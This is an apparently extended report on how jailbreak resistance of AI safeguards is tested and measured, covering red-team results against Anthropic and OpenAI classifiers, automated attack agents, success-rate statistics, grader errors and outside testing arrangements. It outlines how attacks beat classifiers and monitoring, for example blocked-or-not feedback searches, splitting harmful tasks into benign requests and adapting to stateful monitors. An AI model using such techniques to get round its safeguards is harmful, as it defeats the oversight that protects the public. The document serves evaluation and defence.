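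Public benchmarks make models easier to compare but don't remove these problems. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, built version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark from widely known attacks. The benchmark reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's safety results with and without the attacks. A small gap can show that a developer has dealt with familiar attacks. But developers can study those attacks, so scores may improve without a matching gain against new ones.

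In February 2026, MLCommons published a classification of jailbreak techniques, which it said was not a benchmark release. The consortium found that many existing tests relied on informal collections of attacks, covered some types much better than others, and were hard for other organisations to reproduce. A common classification should help with all three problems. But the MLCommons classification covers only single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one prompt, so it leaves out attacks that build up a request over a long conversation. It also doesn't yet cover attacks that combine text with images.

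A benchmark is therefore useful as an entry test. If a model fails, the developer can fix the known problem before paying experts to look for unknown ones.

### The results of January and February 2026

Two results published a month apart show how much the choice of attacker matters. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that more than 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic gave the human attackers sample questions and the grading criteria, and offered rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work.

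Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, a better result than for any earlier version. In tests of the older two-classifier design, Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 in 695,000 queries, a rate that would have produced about four in 198,000 attempts. The difference is encouraging, but with such small numbers luck could explain part of it.

In February, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for two leading classifier systems, Anthropic's and the one that checks requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack's only feedback was whether each request had been blocked. The institute scored the answers by checking them for specific technical details.

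| Target | Average score before the attack | Average score after it | Best of 50 attempts per question | Queries | Query cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 0% | 25.5%; 68% with basic extra prompting | 39.9%; 80.4% with extra prompting | 660,000 | About $330 |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 0% | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | About $210 |

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the average scores exclude attempts that produced no answer. The scores therefore measure how detailed the answers were when the attack got one, not the chance that a single attempt would work.

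The January and February results both involve Claude Sonnet 4.5 but probably concern different classifiers, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Davies and colleagues attacked the classifiers that protected Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. The GPT-5 result dates from 6 and 7 November. Anthropic began its month-long trial of the new system on Sonnet 4.5's ordinary traffic on 1 December. AISI's attack therefore doesn't disprove Anthropic's January claim. The January result also doesn't show that the new system would have stopped AISI's program, because human attackers may not have tried anything like it.

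An earlier public challenge to a version of Anthropic's first-generation classifiers is a fairer comparison. People spent about 3,700 hours attacking that version and found one fully universal jailbreak, but their effort did not rule out a successful automated attack. Anthropic confirmed that AISI's attack would also have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak, and knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had done so using only an outsider's access.

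The $330 covers only the queries. AISI spent months developing the program, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI also used a simple human-written jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals, so the automated part dealt only with the classifiers. An amateur with $330 could not have repeated the work in February. But once someone has a working program, the next attack costs far less than the first.

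AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication and withheld its code, the working attacks and some technical details. Both companies reproduced the attack and developed countermeasures, so later testers should not treat the February figures as a measure of either service's current strength.

### Testing the monitoring as well

AISI's program triggered a very large number of flags while it searched. AISI ran it on accounts exempt from bans, and an ordinary customer would probably have lost access long before the search finished. AISI concluded that developers should look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, because better checks on single exchanges might not be enough.

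A release test that examines only single exchanges could underestimate a service's defenses because it ignores the bans that would have stopped the attacker. It could also overestimate them if the developer assumes that its monitoring would catch a long attack and nobody checks.

Testers can separate these effects by attacking the system twice. In the first run, the developer turns off account bans so that the testers can find out whether the classifiers can be beaten. In the second, normal enforcement applies, and the testers record how many accounts they lose and how soon the developer notices. For example, if half of 660,000 queries raised a flag and the developer closed each account after 50 flags, the attacker would need 6,600 accounts. That would stop most amateurs, but might only slow down a criminal group that buys stolen accounts in bulk.

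The second run should also measure whether the alarm comes before the search succeeds. A search may take hundreds of thousands of queries, but the finished jailbreak can work on new questions immediately. If the monitoring team reviews the flags a week later, it may ban the accounts that developed the jailbreak and miss the account that uses it.

Attackers can also get around monitoring. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a system that groups similar requests from all users and judges each group as a whole, in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. They measured an attack's success rate as the share of 35 harmful requests that it got past the defence within its query limit. The system cut the success rate of AISI's type of attack from 77% to 0%, and that of another automated method from 80% to 9%. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the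 monitoring, success rates rose to as much as 100%.

Sabolić and colleagues built the defence themselves and gave it no information about accounts. A company can also use payment details, identity checks and past behaviour, so the 100% success rate does not predict how often attacks would succeed against a commercial service. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the defence let the request through, without checking whether a model gave a useful answer. Still, the experiment is a good reason to test monitoring before including it in a safety case. Testers should also check whether an attacker can cause the system to block innocent users, since a developer might have to switch off monitoring that does so too often.

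### AI agents as red-teamers

Most automated jailbreak methods follow a search procedure that people designed. In 2026 researchers began using AI agents to design the procedure. An agent writes an attack program, runs it, studies the results and revises the program.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents produced attack programs that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Their best attacks on an open safety model succeeded on up to 80% of unseen questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with at most 50% for the older programs. These attacks required access to the target's internal computations, so outsiders could not run them directly against a closed commercial service. The researchers argue that this kind of automated research should become the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

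*AutoRISE* (2026) describes a coding agent that improves attacks without training any new models. On standard targets, it raised the attack success rate by 17 percentage points over the strongest existing automated method, for $116 in model fees. At that price, even a small testing organisation could afford to use one before a release.

Developers have much larger budgets. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A single chip would need about 80 years to do that much work. The company also planned to continue the automated attacks after release. That much computing shows a serious effort, but a weak method can waste a great deal of it. A reviewer would learn more from a list of what the search found and from knowing whether it rediscovered known jailbreaks.

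OpenAI also has an automated red-teamer called GPT-Red, which it does not plan to release. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, described it as very good, compared with a human red-teamer, at finding exactly what will work. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one class of attacks had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6. The drop suggests that OpenAI fixed a weakness. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 resists other kinds of attack, particularly if OpenAI used GPT-Red's discoveries to train it.

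Keeping such a tool private keeps it from criminals, but also prevents outsiders from judging how strong it is. Developers can partly make up for this by publishing its results against several models. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Anthropic's internal automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. The higher figure shows that the attacks could break at least one model. Anthropic added that most of the tasks were simple and did not represent real cyber use.

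Agents also change what the human testers do. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes one operator running hundreds of attacks in an afternoon and then having to decide which findings reflect a real risk. A company that buys more automated attacks without hiring people to examine the results may have a long list of apparent jailbreaks and not know which ones matter.

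### Deciding where to attack

Testers rarely have time to attack every part of a service equally. A good result in one area may not carry over to another. AISI found that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other requests. Times also differed widely between developers, with Davies reporting about 30 minutes for one company's latest model and five hours for another's. Models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

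The time needed to break safeguards can also change quickly. AISI took about 40 times as long to break one leading system's safeguards as it did for another system released six months earlier. All these figures come from 2024 and 2025. Davies called time a rough measure. It depends on the testers' skill and on what they have already learned from attacking similar systems. The figures are better for comparing defences than for predicting how long a particular criminal would need.

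Safeguards can block some requests and miss others, even within one type of harm. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. A test plan should therefore spread its questions widely within each field before concentrating on the hardest ones. Otherwise a team might spend weeks attacking a well-defended question and miss a related one that the model answers freely.

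### Retesting after a change

A new model can be safer than its predecessor in one field but not in others, so retesting it in only one field can be misleading. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5, the number of universal biology jailbreaks from the expert's set fell from ten to zero. In the other four fields, the number of universal jailbreaks stayed about the same or rose.

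Safeguards can weaken even if nobody changes them, because a more capable model may be able to interpret a disguised request that an older classifier can't. Small product changes also matter. Timm and colleagues found that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason more, so if customers can choose a faster setting with less reasoning, testers should attack that setting too.

Some failures come from the software around the model and the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks. If a configuration error sends a conversation around the classifier, the classifier can't stop a harmful answer. A change to the surrounding software can therefore be enough reason to repeat part of the test.

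Rerunning old jailbreaks, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, takes little effort and can catch weaknesses that have returned. It doesn't replace new attacks, though, and if the budget allows only one new round, testers should use a method that can adapt to the changed system.

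## Measuring resistance and reporting it

After the attacks, a developer has to summarize thousands of transcripts in a few numbers that someone else can judge. The most common is the attack success rate. Two testers can get very different rates from the same transcripts because they count different things as an attack or a success.

### Attempts, requests and attacker budgets

Suppose ten testers each try the same 100 harmful requests five times, for a total of 5,000 attempts. The model gives 250 harmful answers, so the success rate per attempt is 5%. Those answers cover 60 of the 100 requests, so the success rate per harmful request is 60%. Each tester has a budget of 500 attempts to find a universal jailbreak, which the test plan defines as one that unblocks at least 90 of the requests. Nobody finds one, so the success rate per attacker budget is 0%.

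All three figures are correct, and a developer could report any of them as the attack success rate. The rate per attacker budget is usually the most relevant to a release decision because it describes what someone with given resources can achieve. But it depends on how the attacker's goal is defined, and under a strict definition it can leave out the 60 requests that the model did answer.

Confusing these rates can reverse a conclusion. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The original researchers had generated 392 answers to each harmful request with the new method and graded the most promising one, but had graded only a single answer for the older method. The new method may still be better, but we can't conclude that from these two scores.

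Repeating requests many times can produce a success rate similar to that of a clever attack. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each without any jailbreak. They set the model to vary its answers widely and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

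### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1%, someone who makes 392 tries has a 98% chance of at least one success.

Testers often see no successes and want to know how high p could still be. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which n independent tries would all fail only 5% of the time, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The solution is a 95% upper bound on the success rate. For large n it is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the "rule of three."

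Suppose a developer reports no successes in 3,000 tries. The upper bound on the success rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Even at that low rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 0.1%.

The developer would need about 58,000 failed tries to bring the upper bound on that attacker's chance of success down to 5%. In general, it needs about 58 failed tries for every try in the attacker's budget. This is feasible when the attacker is a person typing prompts, but the developer would need more than 38 million failed tries for a program that sends 660,000 queries, as the UK AI Security Institute's did.

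### Why failed attempts are not independent

These formulas assume that every try has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption holds in a real jailbreak test.

The chance of success varies between requests, and an average hides this. Two systems could each give harmful answers to 1% of attempts. In one, every request has a 1% chance of working, so an attacker who repeats a request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. In the other, one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, so repeating a request doesn't help. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a version of this when they made a model's answers more random. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 20% across most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose.

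Many attempts are variations on the same idea, so 3,000 prompts that all disguise the request as fiction amount to little more than one test.

Adaptive attacks violate the independence assumption most seriously, because the attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt. The chance of success can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. A tester who had stopped the institute's program halfway might have reported more than 300,000 queries without a universal jailbreak, even though the program would later find one. For the same reason, the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newer classifiers do not justify the upper bound of 0.0015% that the rule of three would give.

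To estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds, it is better to count whole attackers, or whole runs of an attack program, each with its full budget. The number of failed attempts shows how much work the testers did. Counting attackers or runs makes the sample much smaller. If ten red-teamers all fail within 150 hours, the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26% (the rule of three, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 30%). As many as one in four equally skilled people might therefore succeed. The bound also assumes that the ten worked separately, and it doesn't apply to attackers with better tools.

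### Deciding what counts as a harmful answer

The success rate also depends on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful. A model that stops refusing may still give a vague, incomplete or wrong answer, so a tester who counts every answer that isn't a refusal will report a much higher rate than one who counts only useful help.

AI graders disagree widely about how often models comply with harmful requests. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight graders label the same 900 answers as refusals, evasions, compliance or gibberish. Depending on the grader, the share not labeled as refusals ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%, and the share labeled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

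The lowest figures came from small open models, which researchers like to use because they cost nothing per query. On a second set of 900 answers, one of these models found no cases of compliance. It still agreed with Bin Safi's reference grader on 78% of the answers, because most were plain refusals that any grader could recognise. If a developer reported only the 78% agreement, readers could accept an unreliable grader and mistake an unsafe model for a safe one.

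Bin Safi traced many of the errors to the way the jailbreaks disguised requests. If a model put harmful instructions inside a story, the small graders tended to label the answer evasive because of the story. A simple check is to count how often the grader used each label. If it labeled hundreds of answers evasive and almost none compliant, someone should read the evasive ones.

Testers also need to compare graders' verdicts with those of people, preferably experts who can tell whether a laboratory procedure would work. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, human annotators found compliance in about 27% of one set and 28% of the other, while the reference grader found 17% and 15% on the same items. The samples were small, so these figures are rough. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a person labelled 618 answers and found 494 breaches, while the automated grader found 402. The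 grader missed 31% of the breaches the person found, and 15% of those it reported were false alarms. Most of the answers in the sample had been difficult for the grader, so it would probably do better on ordinary ones.

Other graders make the opposite mistake. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect of both kinds of error as a formula. If the true success rate is α, the grader will on average report

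TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of harmful answers it catches and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags.

Take an invented grader that catches 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. For a weak system with a true success rate of 30%, it reports 22.4%. For a strong system with a true rate of 1%, it reports 2.7%. The same grader flatters the weak system and makes the strong one look almost three times worse than it is. If testers know both error rates, they can correct the result:

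α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the weak system, this gives (0.224 − 0.02) / 0.68, or 30%.

The correction works only if testers measure the grader's error rates on answers from the system and attack being tested. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. It still reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. In practice, graders often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining a request as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

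The test questions can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a well-known jailbreak study and found only one whose answer would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. Success rates above 80% in that category were therefore poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

### Answers made worse by the jailbreak

A jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate, a loss researchers call the "jailbreak tax". In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), the loss reached 91% for some attacks. It didn't consistently rise or fall with a jailbreak's success rate, so testers can't work out one from the other.

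That study found no benefit from using a more capable model, but later evidence from Anthropic suggests there is one. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Stronger models lose less partly because they are better at decoding the ciphers that many jailbreaks use to disguise requests.

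The automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026 reduced Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Those figures don't include account bans.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for frontier models not rely on jailbreaks making the models' answers much worse. They used multiple-choice questions, which are easier than running a long project. A preliminary experiment with an agent task found an average loss of 40% for a version of Opus 4.6. A developer could still argue that a jailbreak weakens its model on such tasks, but should measure the loss for that model and that attack.

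### Time and cost to the first universal jailbreak

Some reports give the time or money that testers needed to find their first universal jailbreak. Readers can compare this figure with an attacker's budget more easily than they can a success rate. It also doesn't require testers to define a single attempt, which is difficult when one attack may involve a long conversation.

If nobody finds a universal jailbreak, testers can only put a lower limit on the time needed to find one. A version of the rule of three gives that limit. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, a search of T hours without one gives a 95% lower bound of about T/3 on the average time needed. In the trial of Anthropic's newer design, attackers searched for more than 1,700 hours without finding one, which would put the average at no less than about 570 hours. Attackers had needed 27 hours on average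 for the older two-classifier design, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Testers probably don't find jailbreaks at a constant rate, because they learn as they work. A hundred people who each spend 17 hours will miss a jailbreak that takes one person 40 hours to develop. A report should therefore give the hours for each tester as well as the total. It should also include the testers who gave up, since averaging only the successful ones makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

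A useful report would also separate the cost of developing an attack from the cost of running it again, including any replacement accounts, and specify whether account bans were in force.

### The resilience gap

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, calculate the MLCommons resilience gap as

safe rate without attacks − safe rate under attack,

where the safe rate is the share of answers that don't violate the benchmark's rules. The same automated grader must judge both runs.

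Here are three invented systems.

| System | Safe without attacks | Safe under attack | Resilience gap | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 91% | 8 points | 2% |
| B | 80% | 76% | 4 points | 2% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100% |

B has a smaller gap than A but gives more than twice as many harmful answers under attack. C has no gap because it refuses everything, which also makes it useless. The gap shows how much the attacks changed a system's behaviour, so a reader needs both safe rates to judge how safe the system is.

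An overall gap can also hide a serious weakness. If a benchmark covers ten kinds of harm equally, a gap of 5 points could mean the system lost 5 points on each, or 50 points on biological weapons and none on the rest. Goel and colleagues therefore report a gap for each kind of harm, and suggest that organisations set a maximum for each before release.

Using the same grader for both runs removes some, but not all, of the grader's errors from the comparison. If the grader misgrades jailbroken answers more often, perhaps because they are in code or inside a story, part of the measured gap will come from grading errors.

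According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the average safe rate of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack. Goel and colleagues tested only models with published weights and did not name them, because this version was meant to test the method. A regulator can't learn much from the average about a commercial service with its own classifiers.

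### False positives

System C shows why developers should report a robustness figure alongside the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. Both figures must come from the same version of the system with the same settings. Otherwise a developer could measure robustness with its safeguards at their strictest, then relax them before measuring false positives.

The false-positive rate also depends on which requests go into the calculation. Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 200 were about biology and all the flags fell on those, the classifiers would be blocking 10% of biology conversations. A report should give the rate both for all traffic and for the field that the safeguards cover.

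Relative figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Constantin reported an 85% cut in Fable 5's biology blocks, but the safeguards had previously blocked almost all biology queries. If people kept asking the same kinds of question, the safeguards may still have blocked roughly one in seven biology queries.

### Comparing rates from different tests

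Chouldechova and colleagues say a comparison of success rates is meaningful when the rates estimate the same thing and each test measures it accurately. They liken comparing rates that estimate different things to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival with the old one. A larger sample wouldn't fix that trial, nor would more attempts fix a comparison between one try per request and the best of 392 tries.

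Companies' headline figures seldom meet these conditions. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that when Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak behind the export controls "in over 99% of cases". OpenAI gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't show that Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak, because Anthropic's measures how often a classifier blocks one known technique, while OpenAI's measures how often a model refuses across a set of jailbreak tests. OpenAI's comparison with its previous model, which scored 59%, is more informative, provided that both models faced the same requests, the same number of tries and the same grader.

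Small choices in how a test is run and graded can change the measured rate considerably. In Bin Safi's experiment, the non-refusal rate was 58.1% for harmful requests from one public collection and 42.8% for those from another, with the same attacks, model and grader. Part of that difference came from the mix of topics, and the rest could have been chance. Bin Safi also had to decide how to label an answer that explains how to protect card data when the request was about stealing it. Counting such answers as evasions instead of refusals raised one grader's non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points.

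The most reliable solution is to rerun an older system on the new test. Any change in that system's rate shows the developer how much of the apparent progress came from changing the test.

### What to demand in a report

Several researchers have proposed lists of what testers should disclose. Bin Safi asks for eight items, including the exact grader and the number of answers it gave each label. Chouldechova and colleagues want a precise definition of what the test measures, and error rates for the grader on each system and attack. Goel and colleagues list records for auditors, such as a log of every prompt and response with the model version and attack settings. Neither the EU code nor the American state laws require all of this, but a regulator or auditor who can ask for documents should demand the following:

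1. **System:** the exact model, classifiers and settings, the test dates, and whether account bans were active.
2. **Goal:** the harmful requests, their source, whether the developer had used them in training, and the definition of success written before the test.
3. **Attackers:** their skill, tools, access and feedback, and their limits on time, queries, money and accounts.
4. **Counts:** the number of attempts, requests and attackers, with the successes for each and the tries allowed per request.
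5. **Uncertainty:** a range for every rate and an upper bound for every zero, based on whole attackers or runs if the attacks adapt.
6. **Grading:** the grader, its instructions, its label counts, and its errors compared with experts.
7. **Usefulness:** how jailbroken answers compare with those of the model without safeguards.
8. **Effort:** the time and cost to the first universal jailbreak, or the effort that failed to find one.
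9. **False positives:** the rate for the same version, in all traffic and in the relevant field.
10. **Comparison:** results for an older or weaker system in the same test.
11. **Disputed results:** every reported break that the developer rejected, with its reasons, and the transcripts for the auditor.

### The Fable 5.1 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, meets several of these demands in its cybersecurity section. It states the attacker's budget and describes an attack that adapts. In the internal test, an AI attacker can make up to 400 calls to the guarded model. The attacker receives feedback when the safeguards block a request, and it can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

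The test also avoids many of the usual grading problems. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting files in an isolated test environment, and an automated check confirms whether the attacker achieved it, so a confident but useless answer doesn't count. Anthropic had removed two tasks and added seven since its earlier reports, so it reran the test on Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 to make the comparison between them much fairer.

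The reporting of uncertainty is weaker. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as "comparably robust" to Fable 5, shows the rates in a chart, and standardised on eight runs per model. If that means eight runs of each task, a task on which the attacker always failed could still have a success rate of up to 31% per run. The text names the types of task but doesn't give the number of tasks. The budget of 400 calls is also small compared with the hundreds of thousands of queries in the UK institute's attack, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a long automated search.

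Anthropic reports that one outside tester, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. By the T/3 rule, finding none in 74 hours is compatible with an average of one universal jailbreak every 25 hours. Attackers needed about that long to get past Anthropic's older biology safeguards, so this test is too small to show that the new safeguards are stronger.

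Trajectory Labs also reported 11 "candidate breaks", and Anthropic explains why it doesn't count them as breaches of its policy. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw, which the policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but splitting up a harmful project is a well-known way to get past a classifier, so an auditor should read the transcripts to see how close the combined answers came to an exploit. In June, Anthropic had also said that a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 wasn't a real one, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported.

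To measure false positives, Anthropic used real traffic from two earlier models and found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. An AI grader decided which sessions were purely defensive, and the description of the test doesn't mention a check by human experts.

Anthropic also reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cyber requests, but does not say in the text how many examples the test contains. A perfect score on 50 examples is compatible with missing 6% of such requests, while one on 5,000 is compatible with missing only 0.06%.

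These results apply to the version that Anthropic tested. The company released an upgraded model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, ten weeks after the date on the card, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). An auditor who wants to judge Fable 5.2 needs new results, preferably from the same test.

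## Testing by governments and independent evaluators

A developer that tests its own safeguards has an interest in a good result, and an auditor who reads its records learns only about the attacks the developer chose. Outside evaluators can try their own attacks, but before launch they need the developer to give them access to the model. The developer therefore largely decides who tests it, which version they receive and when they have to stop. The EU's code of practice limits this freedom for the companies that sign it. In Britain and the United States, testing before release depends on voluntary agreements.

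### The terms of access

AISI and CAISI test models for their governments. Private evaluators include METR; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. The terms of testing varied between companies in late 2025, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute.

| Developer | Outside testers it named | Longest continuous access | Least restricted version it shared | Publication of results |
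|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nine, including AISI and CAISI | Two to three weeks | No refusal training or filters | Needs approval for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind | None | Three to five weeks | Filters switched off | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI | None | More than five weeks | No refusal training or filters | After company review |
| Anthropic | AISI and Apollo Research | Not given | Not given | After company review |
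| Z.ai | A Chinese government institute | Not given | No refusal training or filters | No approval needed after release |

The comparison lists no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. xAI gave its testers the most time but did not name them, so readers couldn't ask them about their findings. OpenAI named its testers but gave them three weeks, or 15 working days, which is less than the 20 working days that the EU code gives as an example.

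Outside testers who examine OpenAI's models before launch work under a confidentiality agreement. They and the company agree on the excerpts that appear in a system card, but OpenAI has the final say. The public may therefore learn of an awkward finding about an unreleased model only in words that OpenAI has approved. Once a model is released, evaluators who test the public version independently can publish without permission.

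Google DeepMind pays its outside testers for their time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company uses the same red-teaming firms for many launches because they already know its rules and safeguards. That saves time and probably produces better attacks. But a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason not to embarrass its client, which is one argument for also having government testers.

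### CAISI's agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release and do related research. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024, which a spokesperson said were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

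Specialists from across the government can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. This is an advantage over private testers, because someone with access to secret weapons research can judge whether a model's answer would work and need not reveal the correct answer to the company. AISI has also argued that state evaluators are unusually well placed to assess risks to national security.

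The announcement mentions both capability and risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, CAISI also examined safeguards when it tested GPT-5. NIST describes the product improvements that follow testing as voluntary. CAISI can tell a company that its safeguards failed, but nothing in the announcement lets it require a fix or delay a launch.

### Why testers receive models with fewer safeguards

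NIST says developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so it can evaluate their capabilities and risks thoroughly. Anthropic's results on ExploitBench show why this is necessary. The benchmark measures how far a model can get towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 gained full control of the target program for more than half of the flaws. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so tests of Fable 5 alone would not have revealed this ability.

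AISI received different versions of Mythos 5 for different tests, and assessed capabilities on early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. In 6 of 10 attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. No model AISI had tested could finish a similar simulation that included basic security defences. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, poorly protected networks once it was inside them, though the simulations had no human defenders.

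AISI received the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards for testing. A safeguard test requires the exact version that customers will use, whereas an early checkpoint can give a useful first estimate of a model's abilities, even if later training improves them.

### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak obtained prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI published the card on 23 April 2026 and went ahead with the release.

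OpenAI also had evidence from outside red-teamers, who had attacked the cyber safeguards in separate campaigns. The launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that they had found and OpenAI had verified. But that is weak evidence about what AISI would have found on a second attempt, because its first attempt succeeded so quickly.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and the company did not make the release conditional on AISI's retest. The original attack took six hours, so fixing the configuration and repeating the test would probably have taken days rather than months, which seems a small delay for independent evidence about a known, serious weakness.

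### Repeated failures in GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI arranged several rounds of testing for its next model, GPT-5.6, whose most capable version is called Sol. Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI could read the exact policy that the safeguards enforced, read the written reasoning of the system that checked conversations, and see how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks as an agent, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. The jailbreaks also did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

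After each round, OpenAI improved the system in response to the findings, so AISI's later rounds tested some of the earlier repairs. For this release, OpenAI also added classifiers that monitor Sol's internal computations and can pause an answer while another system determines whether to block it. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. But OpenAI does not say that AISI tested the repairs made after the last round, and AISI expected further red teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

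Four private red-teaming firms also tested the system for more than a month from 3 June, and OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything they found. OpenAI also took the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search and tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark that requires models to reproduce known software flaws. The jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

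The fall from 10% to zero applies only to that one jailbreak. AISI succeeded in every round, which suggests that OpenAI was fixing individual weaknesses faster than it was removing their common cause.

Whether OpenAI should have delayed GPT-5.6 is debatable. OpenAI knew when it released the model that AISI, its most successful outside tester, expected to break the safeguards again. But the company argued that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks, and that account monitoring would stop some attackers who got past the other safeguards. AISI also had extra access, so an outsider would probably need longer than a few hours to break the safeguards.

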